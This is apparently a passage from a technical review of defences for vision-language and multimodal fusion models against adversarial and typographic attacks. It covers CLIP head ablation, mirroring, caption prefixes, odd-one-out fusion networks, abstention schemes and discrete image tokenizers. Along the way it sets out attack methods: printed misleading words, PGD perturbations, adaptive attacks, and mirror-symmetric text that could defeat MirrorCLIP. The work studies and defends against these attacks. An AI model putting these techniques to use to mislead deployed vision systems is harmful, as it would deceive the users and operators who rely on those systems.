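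Changing the prompt appeared even more effective in a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Warning the model that the image might be perturbed raised its COCO score under APGD from 12.5 to 91.5. Putting random characters before the instruction instead raised it to 94.6, so the gain did not depend on the warning's meaning. The perturbation most likely worked only with the exact prompt the attacker had used to compute it. When Malik and colleagues tried altered prompts against the ensemble attack, an ordinary LLaVA improved only marginally.

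## Stopping the image encoder from reading text in pictures

The hardened encoders described so far resist small changes spread over all the pixels of an image. An attacker can also write a word on a piece of paper and stick it to the object being photographed. This is called a typographic attack, and it requires no computation or access to the model. For example, CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" appears on the photograph. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing the problem in 2021. It also cites tests of 99 vision-language models on SCAM, a dataset of real photographs with misleading words in them. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% in those tests.

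Separate encoders give no protection here, because the written word is part of the picture and enters through the image encoder. CLIP's training teaches that encoder to read, because captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, and recognising those words makes it easier to match picture and caption. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that brings the image embedding closer to the right caption, whether it is the shape of a goose or the letters of the word "goose". Both can move the embedding towards "a photo of a goose", and the similarity score does not distinguish between them.

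### The attention heads that carry written words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the point in the image encoder at which written words reach the summary vector. They printed a wrong label at a random position on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained simple linear classifiers on the summary vector after each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% after the last layer in every model tested. The final embedding therefore contains information about both the object and the word.

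Most of this information arrived through the attention layers, each of which runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. To find the heads responsible, the team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little. The score of head i in layer ℓ measures how much of its attention falls on the text:

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in \mathrm{text}} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

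Here A is the attention from the summary token to patch t of image x, excluding the token's attention to itself. In the ViT-B model, most heads did not attend disproportionately to the text region. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network.

Dyslexify tests the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, because a high score does not prove that a head does harm. It switches a head off by replacing its contribution to the summary vector with zero, then measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without the printed labels. The head's contributions to the patch vectors remain, and none of the model's weights change. The head stays off if accuracy on the labelled pictures rises and the total loss of accuracy on clean pictures remains below one percentage point. The search ends when a head would break that limit, or after ten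 heads in a row bring no improvement. The method switched off 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B. The largest share it switched off in any of the five models was 29 of 288, in ViT-L.

| Image encoder | Clean, original | Clean, Dyslexify | Wrong label, original | Wrong label, Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% |
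| ViT-G | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% |

The gain of "up to 22.06%" in the paper's abstract is ViT-G's increase in percentage points. The labels had also reduced ViT-G's accuracy the most. Dyslexify recovered about 60% of that loss, compared with about 72% in each of the other four models. On three datasets of objects with misleading notes attached, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points, so the chosen heads also matter for text other than the printed labels used to select them.

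The one-point limit on lost accuracy on clean images applies only to ImageNet-100, the dataset the search monitors. ViT-L lost more on other clean datasets, including 1.2 points on pictures of food and 1.7 on aircraft types. These losses are still small compared with those from adversarially training the same encoder against pixel changes.

Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one is not feasible because written text is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot optimise it against the defence. That rules out gradient methods such as PGD, but an attacker can still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever misleads the defended model. The reported accuracies are averages over labels not chosen this way, so they probably overstate how well the defence would do against a persistent attacker.

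### The cost of not reading

Dyslexify deliberately makes a model worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested this on IIIT5K, a collection of word images, by asking each model to pick the right word from a list. With the shorter list, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG. A model altered in this way would be a poor choice for reading road signs or sorting invoices. The larger models still recognised about half of the words, so written text still reaches their embeddings.

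In other uses, reading the text in pictures has little value. Diagnosing a skin lesion from its appearance doesn't depend on any words in the photograph, so the developer loses almost nothing by stopping the encoder from reading them. The team tested Dyslexify on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading labels reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised accuracy on the mislabelled pictures to 81.4%, and accuracy on unlabelled pictures rose slightly, to 84.4%.

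X-rays, by contrast, often carry a letter such as "R", which marks the right side of the body. Hufe and colleagues found that printed words were easier to recover from the embeddings of a related X-ray model than from those of the lesion model. They suggest that such markers in the training data are the reason. This fits the idea that an image encoder learns to read when its training pictures contain useful text.

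### Changing the captions or mirroring the picture

Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns one vector that goes before the class name in each caption, like an extra word. It trains this vector on pictures with misleading labels so that the captions match the objects instead of the written words. The image embedding still contains the written word, but the word has less influence on which caption matches the image.

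Hufe and colleagues compared the two methods on ViT-L. Dyslexify did better on two of the three datasets with attached notes, by 71.0% to 62.2% and by 76.4% to 71.8%. Defense-Prefix did much better on the third, by 82.8% to 60.6%. Defense-Prefix also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures by 1.9 points, probably because its training used the same classes, but lowered accuracy on aircraft by 3.4 points. It works only where CLIP's text encoder processes the captions, so it cannot help LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder.

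*CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a dog in a mirror still looks like a dog, whereas a mirrored word is usually meaningless. Its method, MirrorCLIP, requires no training and runs the image encoder on the picture and on its mirror image, which gives two embeddings, X and X^f. On ten ordinary datasets, the cosine similarity of the two averaged 0.985. Adding misleading words to the pictures lowered this to 0.823.

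MirrorCLIP then compares the embeddings value by value. Where the sign changes between X and X^f, it treats that position as textual, and where the sign stays the same, as visual. In one example, 16 of 512 positions changed sign before the team added a word and 141 afterwards. With M_v equal to 1 at the visual positions and 0 elsewhere, the embedding used for recognising objects is

$$X_v = X^f + X \odot M_v$$

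where ⊙ multiplies the vectors position by position. The first term comes from the mirrored picture, in which the word has lost its meaning. The second adds back the visual positions of the original, partly in case the attacker has written the word in mirror writing.

A similar formula extracts the textual part, so MirrorCLIP can still read text. Using the textual part, the model identified the added word in 74.0% of cases, compared with 39.3% using the ordinary embedding. Wang and colleagues report that MirrorCLIP was better than Defense-Prefix at recognising objects, by 4.2 points on real photographs and 5.9 on synthetic attacks. However, it needs a second pass through the image encoder for every picture.

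An attacker who knows about the mirroring can get around it with text that looks the same in a mirror, such as "TOOT" in capitals or any word shown together with its reflection. The two embeddings would then agree, and the method would treat the writing as part of the object.

### Finding the heads without class labels

Dyslexify's score records where a head directs its attention, but not what information the head takes from there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, measure both. They draw random directions u in the space of a head's outputs, each standing for a feature that the head might carry. For each patch j, they calculate how much the feature would grow if the head paid slightly more attention to that patch:

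$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,\big(V_j(u) - F(u)\big)$$

A_j is the attention on patch j, and s_j is that patch's raw attention score. V_j(u) is the strength of the feature in that patch, and F(u) is its attention-weighted average over all patches. The result is positive for patches that carry more of the feature than the average. A head scores high if these positive values are concentrated on patches with text, after adjusting for the size of the text region. By default, the method selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above the mean of their layer. In those heads, it makes the summary token attend only to itself, so the token receives nothing from the patches.

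This selection requires pictures with added text in known positions, but no class labels or repeated accuracy tests. It used 1,280 images and took less than a minute per model. Dyslexify's search took six and a half hours for ViT-L on the full ImageNet-100 training set, although Hufe and colleagues say searching a much smaller subset finds nearly the same heads.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on the same five sizes of CLIP. The table gives average accuracy. The first row is calculated from their results for the individual models, and the second Dyslexify row uses the figures that Hufe and colleagues published. The last attacked dataset, IN-100-Text, contains ImageNet pictures to which an image editor has added words as neon signs, billboards and the like.

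| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, small sample | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, as published | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

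The paper claims an average advantage of 6.1 points over Dyslexify, but that figure refers to the version with the small sample. Against the published figures, the lead is about 4.6 points on the three datasets that both cover. Disentangling and PAINT have fewer than 200 pictures each, so one picture changes a model's score on either by more than half a point.

The averages also don't show that Defense-Prefix helped the largest model much less. On Disentangling, it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 84.4% for ViT-B, but only from 48.3% to 50.0% for ViT-bigG. The two methods that switch off heads still clearly helped the largest model.

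In the follow-up paper *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the loss on clean pictures by switching heads off only when necessary. They record each selected head's average contribution to the summary vector on pictures without text. At test time, they suppress a head only if its contribution exceeds that average by a set number of standard deviations. Hufe and colleagues had already found that the highest-scoring head in ViT-B paid more attention to the patches when a picture contained text, even if the text was just a watermark.

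With one of the follow-up's two ways of choosing heads, conditional suppression reduced the average accuracy loss on clean pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points. It also weakened the protection, with accuracy on Disentangling falling from 82.4% to 76.8%. The largest model benefited most. Permanent suppression had lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 points, well above the loss of up to 1% stated in the abstract, while conditional suppression lowered it by 0.4. Conditional suppression probably does little to preserve the encoder's ability to read, though, since a street sign or a document activates the same heads as a misleading label.

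### From CLIP's encoder to models that write answers

Dyslexify keeps written words out of the summary vector only, but LLaVA and similar models use the image encoder's patch vectors, so the words remain available to the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and did not test such models.

Liu and colleagues tested switching off selected attention heads in three families of current open models with the same basic design. Many of these encoders have no summary token, so the team assumed that the first patch plays that role when scoring the heads. They then set the entire output of the selected heads to zero for all patches. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading words, and averaged accuracy over three levels of difficulty.

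| Model | Original | Heads switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.2% | 49.8% |

None of these gains exceeds two points, though the abstract calls them substantial. The same method raised CLIP's average accuracy by 17 to 27 points. The gains may be smaller here because the first patch is a poor substitute for a summary token, or because these models, which need to read charts and documents, carry text through many more heads than the method selected. Switching the heads off did little harm to accuracy on clean pictures, which changed by between −0.3% and +0.6%.

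A larger language model did not reliably improve accuracy under attack. Accuracy rose with size in Gemma3 but fell in InternVL3.5, and the largest Qwen model did worse than the middle one, possibly because it activates only about three billion of its parameters for each token. The scores measure both resistance to misleading words and general skill at answering questions, so they cannot isolate the effect of size on resistance.

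These models have a potential advantage over CLIP because the language model receives the question together with the patch vectors. It could in principle use the writing when the question is about a sign and ignore it when the question is about an object. CLIP mixes the object and the word in the image embedding before comparing it with any caption.

### Detecting the text separately

A developer can also obscure any text in a picture before it reaches the encoder. Hufe and colleagues ran an ordinary text detector on each picture and blurred every region where it found text. On ImageNet-100 with misleading labels, this method beat Dyslexify in all five models, by between 1.7 and 10.8 points. With blurring, ViT-G's accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 68.8% for Dyslexify and 83.2% on clean pictures. Blurring changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and adding Dyslexify to it gave no consistent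 gain.

The detector has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are turned off. Blurring also fails if the detector misses the text, and the test used printed labels in three common fonts, which are easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note. But blurring works with any model, including those that use the patch vectors. A text recognition program could also preserve the words by extracting them before they are blurred and passing them on separately, marked as writing found in the picture. This would keep objects and words separate, which CLIP's two encoders do not do, although a language model that receives the words could still give them too much weight.

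*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes a related defence for commercial models whose internal workings are not public. The method finds the text in the picture most likely to affect the answer to the current question. It then makes two copies of the picture, replaces that text in each with a different text unrelated to the question or the image, and chooses the final answer by checking whether the answers for the edited copies agree. An answer that stays the same when the words change probably depends on the object. In tests on four models, *QuISE* reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%, presumably the shares of misled answers that the method corrects and of correct answers that it spoils. The low harm rate comes from benchmarks of typographic attacks and may not carry over to documents, where the right answer depends on the text that the method replaces.

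## Fusion networks that discount the input that disagrees

The defences described so far mostly try to keep one image encoder's output correct. Fusion can also protect a model with several inputs when an attacker can alter only one, because the others still contain evidence of the right answer. Suppose a self-driving car has a camera and two separate depth measurements. If an attacker perturbs the camera image to hide a truck that both depth measurements show, the disagreement is a reason to ignore the camera, whereas a camera-only model would have no other input to check the image against.

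Networks that discount the input that disagrees are the strongest argument for fusion as a defence. They require that the inputs carry overlapping information, that the attacker cannot alter some of them, and that the model can ignore a corrupted input. The LLaVA models with two image encoders could not ignore a corrupted input.

### How far averaging helps

Take a model with an image branch and a text branch, each of which gives every class a score. A branch's margin is the score of the right class minus that of its strongest rival. The image branch favours the right class by 2, the text branch favours it by 3, and the model averages the two. An attack that lowers the image margin by s causes a wrong answer when

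$$\frac{(2-s)+3}{2} < 0, \quad \text{that is, when } s > 5$$

An attacker needs a shift of more than 2 to make the image branch wrong on its own, and more than 5 when its margin is averaged with the text branch's. A shift of 6 lowers the image margin to −4 and the average to −0.5, so the model gives the wrong answer even though the text margin is still 3 in favour of the right one. A model that dropped the image would stay correct however large the shift.

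With two branches and two classes, averaging probabilities gives the same decision as averaging scores, because the average probability of the right class exceeds one half exactly when the two margins add up to more than zero. With three branches, the two methods can disagree. If two intact branches each give the right class a probability above 75%, averaging probabilities selects that class whatever the third branch outputs. Raw scores are unbounded, so one corrupted branch can outweigh any number of others.

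Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, derived a general lower bound for this kind of late fusion. For branches with weights w₁ and w₂ and margins ξ₁ and ξ₂, the smallest change to the inputs that can bring the model to a tie has a size R of at least

$$R \ge \frac{M}{\sqrt{w_1^2\tau_1^2 + w_2^2\tau_2^2}}, \quad \text{with } M = w_1\xi_1 + w_2\xi_2$$

The Lipschitz constant τ of a branch is the most that its margin can change per unit of change in its input. R is the Euclidean length of the change to both inputs together. With the example's margins, equal weights, and both Lipschitz constants set to 1, the bound is about 3.5. This is less than 5 because the attacker can alter both inputs. If only the image can change, the second term under the root disappears and the bound is 5, as in the example.

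The constants matter more than the margins. An encoder without adversarial training can be very steep. If τ for the image branch is 100, the text increases the guaranteed radius for an image attack from 0.02 to 0.05, which is still tiny. Gong and colleagues conclude that larger margins make a model more robust, but this is true only if the constants stay the same. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both margins and constants by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. The proof also uses the same weights before and after the attack, so it does not cover models whose weights depend on the input.

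The paper's experiments used random noise and blanked-out text instead of attacks. On pairs of user-generated images and texts labelled by sentiment, with moderate noise, a text-only model was right in 69.5% of cases and ordinary late fusion in 63.5%, so adding the image reduced accuracy under noise alone. The paper's training method, which uses the more reliable branch to train the weaker one to rule out wrong classes, raised late fusion to 74.0%.

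### Ordinary fusion with one attacked input

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested what happens when an attacker alters one input out of three. They had first presented the work in 2021 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Their models performed three tasks:

- recognising actions such as cutting or washing in kitchen videos, from the frames, the motion between frames and the sound
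- detecting cars, pedestrians and cyclists on the road, from a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and a depth map estimated from two cameras
- judging whether speakers in film reviews are positive or negative, from their words, voice and face

The attacks were white-box. Those on images and sound used ten steps of PGD, with ε = 8/256 for the kitchen frames and faces and 16/256 for the driving data. The text attack replaced one word per sentence.

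The intact inputs gave ordinary fused models little protection, even though they outnumbered the attacked one. A model that joined the three sets of features recognised 30.2% of kitchen actions without an attack and none when any one input was attacked. Averaging the scores of three separately trained models also produced no correct answers under attack. Yang and colleagues found that, on the kitchen and driving tasks, fused models did not do significantly better than a single-input model under the same attack.

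The attacker did not need to know how the model combined its inputs. The team computed perturbations on a single-input classifier and transferred them to the fused kitchen models, which then recognised at most 0.5% of actions.

### The odd-one-out network

The defence by Yang and colleagues starts from a fused model trained on clean data. A separate encoder turns each of the model's k inputs into features, z₁ to z_k. The defence freezes these encoders and adds two new parts between them and the final layers.

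The first part, the odd-one-out network o, receives all the features and outputs k + 1 probabilities. Each of the first k is the probability that the corresponding input is the attacked one, and the last is the probability that all the inputs are clean. To estimate these probabilities, the network has to learn which combinations of features normally occur together.

The second part consists of k + 1 small fusion networks. Network e₁ combines all features except z₁, network e₂ combines all except z₂, and so on, while the last network combines everything. The model runs all of them and weights their outputs by the probabilities:

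$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i \, e_i(z)$$

Suppose a model has three inputs, and an attack on the camera leads to the probabilities 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05. The fusion network that excludes the camera then gets 90% of the weight. The other three networks, which still use the camera, share the remaining 10%, so the defence reduces the influence of the corrupted input but does not remove it.

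The two new parts train together. For each training example, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model processes the clean inputs. The loss rewards the odd-one-out network for reporting that nothing is wrong and the whole model for giving the right answer.
2. PGD, or word replacement for text, perturbs the first input so as to make the current model fail, including its odd-one-out network. The loss now rewards naming the first input as the culprit and still giving the right answer.
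3. The same happens for each of the other inputs in turn.
4. The losses are added up, and one update changes the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers.

Training only these parts updates about 3.3% of the driving model's weights. This saves less computation than the figure suggests, because every PGD step must still pass through the frozen encoders to reach the pixels. In the kitchen model, the new parts also have more parameters than the encoders, 57.9 million compared with 30.8 million.

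### Results against an attack on one input

The table compares the defence with ordinary fusion and with an earlier method, gated fusion, which multiplies each input's features by a learned weight. The team trained the gated models on attacked inputs too. The last column shows the results of a separate model that never receives the attacked input, which is roughly what perfect detection would achieve. The driving scores are average precision for cars, which reflects both missed cars and false alarms, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

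| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Gated fusion | Odd-one-out | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | None | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 | – |
| | Frames | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars | None | 93.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| | Camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | Laser depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
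| | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews | None | 79.8 | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| | Voice | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Face | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Words | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The odd-one-out model scores within six points of the last column in every case. On clean inputs, its accuracy rose slightly on two tasks and fell by about three points for cars, a drop within the variation the team found between different parts of the validation data.

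The defence works best when the inputs carry much of the same information. On the driving data, each input alone is nearly sufficient, with a precision for cars of 87.0 to 92.9, compared with 93.5 for all three together. The odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93.5% of the time. On the kitchen videos, accuracy is 19.0% with the best single input and 30.2% with all three, so each input contributes something the others lack. The network identified the attacked input 73% to 89% of the time and correctly classified only 66.8% of clean examples as clean.

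On film reviews, the only task with text, most of the gain may come from training the fusion layers on attacked inputs rather than from detecting the attacked input. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained odd-one-out network with a random one, accuracy under the word attack was 63.0%, compared with 66.1% for the full defence and 39.5% for ordinary fusion. Under the voice attack, the random version did slightly better than the full defence. The trained network helped more when the attack was on the face, and it raised clean accuracy from 75.4% to 82.0%. On the other two tasks, the random version failed almost as badly as ordinary fusion.

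Yang and colleagues also compared their defence with adversarial training of the whole film-review model. The adversarially trained model scored higher under attack (69.9% to 74.4%) than on clean inputs (61.2%). An effective attack cannot raise a model's score, so either the attack was weak or something went wrong in the comparison. This is therefore poor evidence that the odd-one-out defence is better.

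The attacks on the defence itself may also have been too weak. They used full knowledge of the model, but ten steps of PGD is a short search, and the design could mask gradients. Once the odd-one-out network assigns a very high probability to the camera being the perturbed input, the camera's features have almost no weight in the output. Small changes to the picture then barely affect the loss, which leaves PGD little gradient to follow. An attacker could add a term to the objective that keeps that probability low. The team did attack the features directly, which bypasses the encoders, and the defended kitchen model still recognised 21% to 24% of actions.

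The defence also depends on keeping the encoders separate. In a preliminary test on sports and other action videos, Yang and colleagues gave models two to five frames of a video and attacked one frame. Under attack, a late-fusion model, which processed each frame separately and averaged the results, had an accuracy of 46.9% to 67.0%. An early-fusion model, which joined the frames before the first layer, had only 16.3% to 22.5%, although the two models were similarly accurate when no frame was attacked. Yang and colleagues suggest that in early fusion the attacked frame distorts the features of the clean ones. An odd-one-out network would then have no intact features to compare.

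### Image and text without a third input

A vision-language model usually has only an image and a text. If they conflict, the conflict alone does not show which one is false, because there is no majority. A network could still learn that perturbed images tend to produce unusual features, but it would then be an ordinary attack detector that gains little from the text. Yang and colleagues studied only models with at least three inputs, of which the attacker alters one.

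In many tasks, the image and text are supposed to differ. Contradiction is one of the possible answers in visual entailment, so a network that discounts the image whenever it conflicts with the sentence would discard the evidence for that answer. A hateful meme may pair a harmless picture with a harmless sentence and be offensive only because of the contrast. In question answering, the text usually contains no answer to compare with the picture.

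The defence suits cases in which a trustworthy text describes the same thing as the image, such as a radiologist's report stored separately from the X-ray. It is less suited to a user asking an assistant about a picture from an unknown website. The user's question is trustworthy but gives little information about what the picture shows. A caption gives much more, but whoever uploads a manipulated picture can usually write the caption too.

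### Refusing to answer when two models disagree

A system that cannot identify which signal is false can decline to answer. *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called Multi-Shield that does this. An ordinary image classifier first chooses a class. CLIP then compares the same picture with one caption per class, such as "Picture of a parrot". If CLIP ranks the classifier's choice first, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

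The captions are a fixed list and contain no information about the particular picture. Multi-Shield therefore compares two image models that both receive the attacked picture, and the text only provides the labels. It offers protection because it is difficult to mislead both models in the same way.

The team tested it with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on 22 combinations of model and dataset, four of which appear below. An abstention counts as an error in clean accuracy but as a success in accuracy under attack. The adaptive attack is designed to make both models predict the same wrong class.

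| Classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, Multi-Shield | Attacked, alone | Multi-Shield, attack on classifier only | Multi-Shield, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 88.7% | 87.0% | 66.8% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 75.1% | 67.1% | 27.0% | 89.4% | 32.5% |
| Caltech-101, ordinary training | 97.2% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 97.1% | 71.3% |

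The drop in clean accuracy is the share of images that the classifier got right but the system rejected. It averages about 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000, it is 7.1 to 8.0 points, although the paper's text gives roughly 6%. The system therefore rejects about one in ten correct answers on ImageNet. Villani and colleagues do not report how many images it rejects in total, which would include some that the classifier got wrong.

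The high scores under the simple attack come mostly from rejecting pictures. In the first row, the system rejected 91.8% of the pictures and classified none correctly. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the rejected pictures, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working would have succeeded.

Under the adaptive attack, the system abstained much less often, and adversarially trained classifiers lost most of the benefit. They gained 1.3 to 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 to 7.1 on ImageNet. Every ImageNet model lost at least as much on clean pictures as it gained under this attack.

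The ordinary classifiers gained much more, up to 74 points, but these figures are less convincing. An attack on either model alone reduces its accuracy to about zero. The gains arise partly because misleading both at once is harder, but the attack may also have missed perturbations that would have worked. The gains also vary widely with the classifier. On STL-10, another set of photographs, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 61.2% with one network and 17.2% with another, although both scored about zero without Multi-Shield.

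### Attacks on one input and on all of them

*Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence on fusing images with text. The researchers trained models to classify patients as normal or abnormal from two chest X-rays and a written report, and combined the inputs in three ways. Their "early fusion" model joins the features of separate encoders, so it combines the inputs later than most early-fusion models do. Their late-fusion model uses a small trained layer to combine the outputs of separate classifiers. The third model just adds up the classifiers' scores.

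The table gives F1 scores. The last column shows what the attacked input achieved by itself.

| Attack | Joined features | Late fusion | Added scores | Attacked input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 | – |
| PGD on images, ε = 0.03 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| PGD on images, ε = 0.2 | 18.7 | 83.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Synonyms in the report | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 | 37.3 |
| Half of the words deleted | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
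| PGD at 0.03 and synonyms | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 | – |
| PGD at 0.03 and deletion | 46.6 | 48.1 | 9.9 | – |

Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining inputs makes a model more robust. For late fusion, the table supports this only when the attacker alters the images. Under both text attacks, late fusion did slightly worse than the text classifier alone. Adding the scores gave little protection against PGD even at the smaller radius of 0.03 (about 8/255), as expected from the worked example when one branch shifts a lot.

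Late fusion probably withstood the image attacks because its final layer relies mainly on the report, which often states the diagnosis outright. A transfer test supports this. Images perturbed against the late-fusion model at ε = 0.2 reduced the F1 score of the version with added scores to zero, while the late-fusion model still scored 83.5. The attack had evidently corrupted the image branch, but the final layer gave that branch little weight. This helps if only the images are at risk, but the final layer has a fixed preference for text and does not detect conflicts between the inputs.

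The text attacks are also hard to interpret. Some substitutions produced nonsense, such as "The lungs are authorize", which a doctor would notice at once. The scores after deletion are not much better than guessing. About 64% of the patients are abnormal, so if F1 refers to that class, a model that called every patient abnormal would score 78.

The financial experiments in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* use two images and no text. The models predict whether the price of gold will rise or fall the next day from two pictures of the same 15 trading days. The experiments include attacks on each picture separately and on both. Scores are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is chance and −1 means every prediction is wrong. The PGD attacks used ε = 1/255.

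| Model | Clean | Price image attacked | Indicator image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Small network, late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | 0.095 | −0.774 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Late fusion clearly helped the small network against an attack on the indicator image, but an attack on the price image pushed the score just below chance. Under the joint attack, late fusion still lost less than early fusion, but neither model remained useful. The ResNet-18 scores show that one intact input does not guarantee protection. Even without an attack, the models scored close to chance and had little skill to lose, which limits what these results show about more capable models.

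In both studies, the best results came from late fusion when one input was left intact. An attacker who can reach every input has more options, as the combined attacks on CLIP and ALBEF also showed, and can change some inputs more than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply the size of each input's features by the size of their gradient to estimate how much a small change to those features would raise the loss. Attacks that used more of a fixed budget on the input with the highest product did more damage than attacks that treated all inputs alike.

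The same estimate can guide a defence. The team trained adversarially with an added penalty on large gradients that is heaviest for the most vulnerable inputs. They report robustness gains of 11% to 22% on three datasets. These attacks changed the encoded features directly, so the gains may not carry over to attacks on the original images and text.

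## Early fusion with discrete image tokens: FuseLIP, UniTok and Chameleon

When a model joins image and text at its first layer, an odd-one-out network has no separate features to compare, but many such models have a discrete image tokenizer that might protect them. The tokenizer replaces an image with codebook entries that can go in the same sequence as the text. If the tokenizer maps a perturbed image to the same entries as the original, the attack has no effect on the rest of the model.

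### Vector quantisation

The usual method is vector quantisation. An encoder first converts the image into vectors h_1 to h_T. The tokenizer then compares each vector with a codebook of K vectors, e_1 to e_K, which its developers fixed during training, and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

$$q_i = \arg\min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \|h_i - e_k\|_2$$

The number q_i is the image token. The rest of the model depends only on these tokens and never receives h_i itself.

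Real codebooks have thousands of entries, but suppose one has only three: A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 3). Suppose also that the encoder outputs (1.5, 0.5) for one part of a clean image.

| Encoder output | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5), clean | 1.58 | 2.55 | 2.92 | A |
| (1.8, 0.5), small perturbation | 1.87 | 2.26 | 3.08 | A |
| (2.1, 0.5), larger perturbation | 2.16 | 1.96 | 3.26 | B |

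The small perturbation disappears because the token is still A. The larger one moves the encoder's output by only 0.6, but the vector for this part of the image changes from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Quantisation therefore removes shifts that stay within one cell of the codebook and can magnify those that cross a boundary.

If the nearest entry is at distance d₁ and the next nearest at d₂, the token cannot change if the shift is smaller than (d₂ − d₁)/2, which is about 0.48 for the clean vector in the example. Whether this protects a model depends on how far an attack can move the encoder's output, which may be a long way if the encoder has had no adversarial training. An image also has many tokens. If each of 128 tokens independently had a 99% chance of staying the same, all of them would stay the same in only 28% of images.

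A coarser codebook has larger cells, so it rounds away more of a perturbation but also more of the picture. In *UniTok*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that quantising with a codebook of about 16,000 entries lowered average accuracy on visual questions by 2.1 points. Their own tokenizer, UniTok, splits each vector into eight parts and quantises each part with its own codebook of 4,096 entries, so one position in the image can take 4,096⁸ (about 8 × 10²⁸) values.

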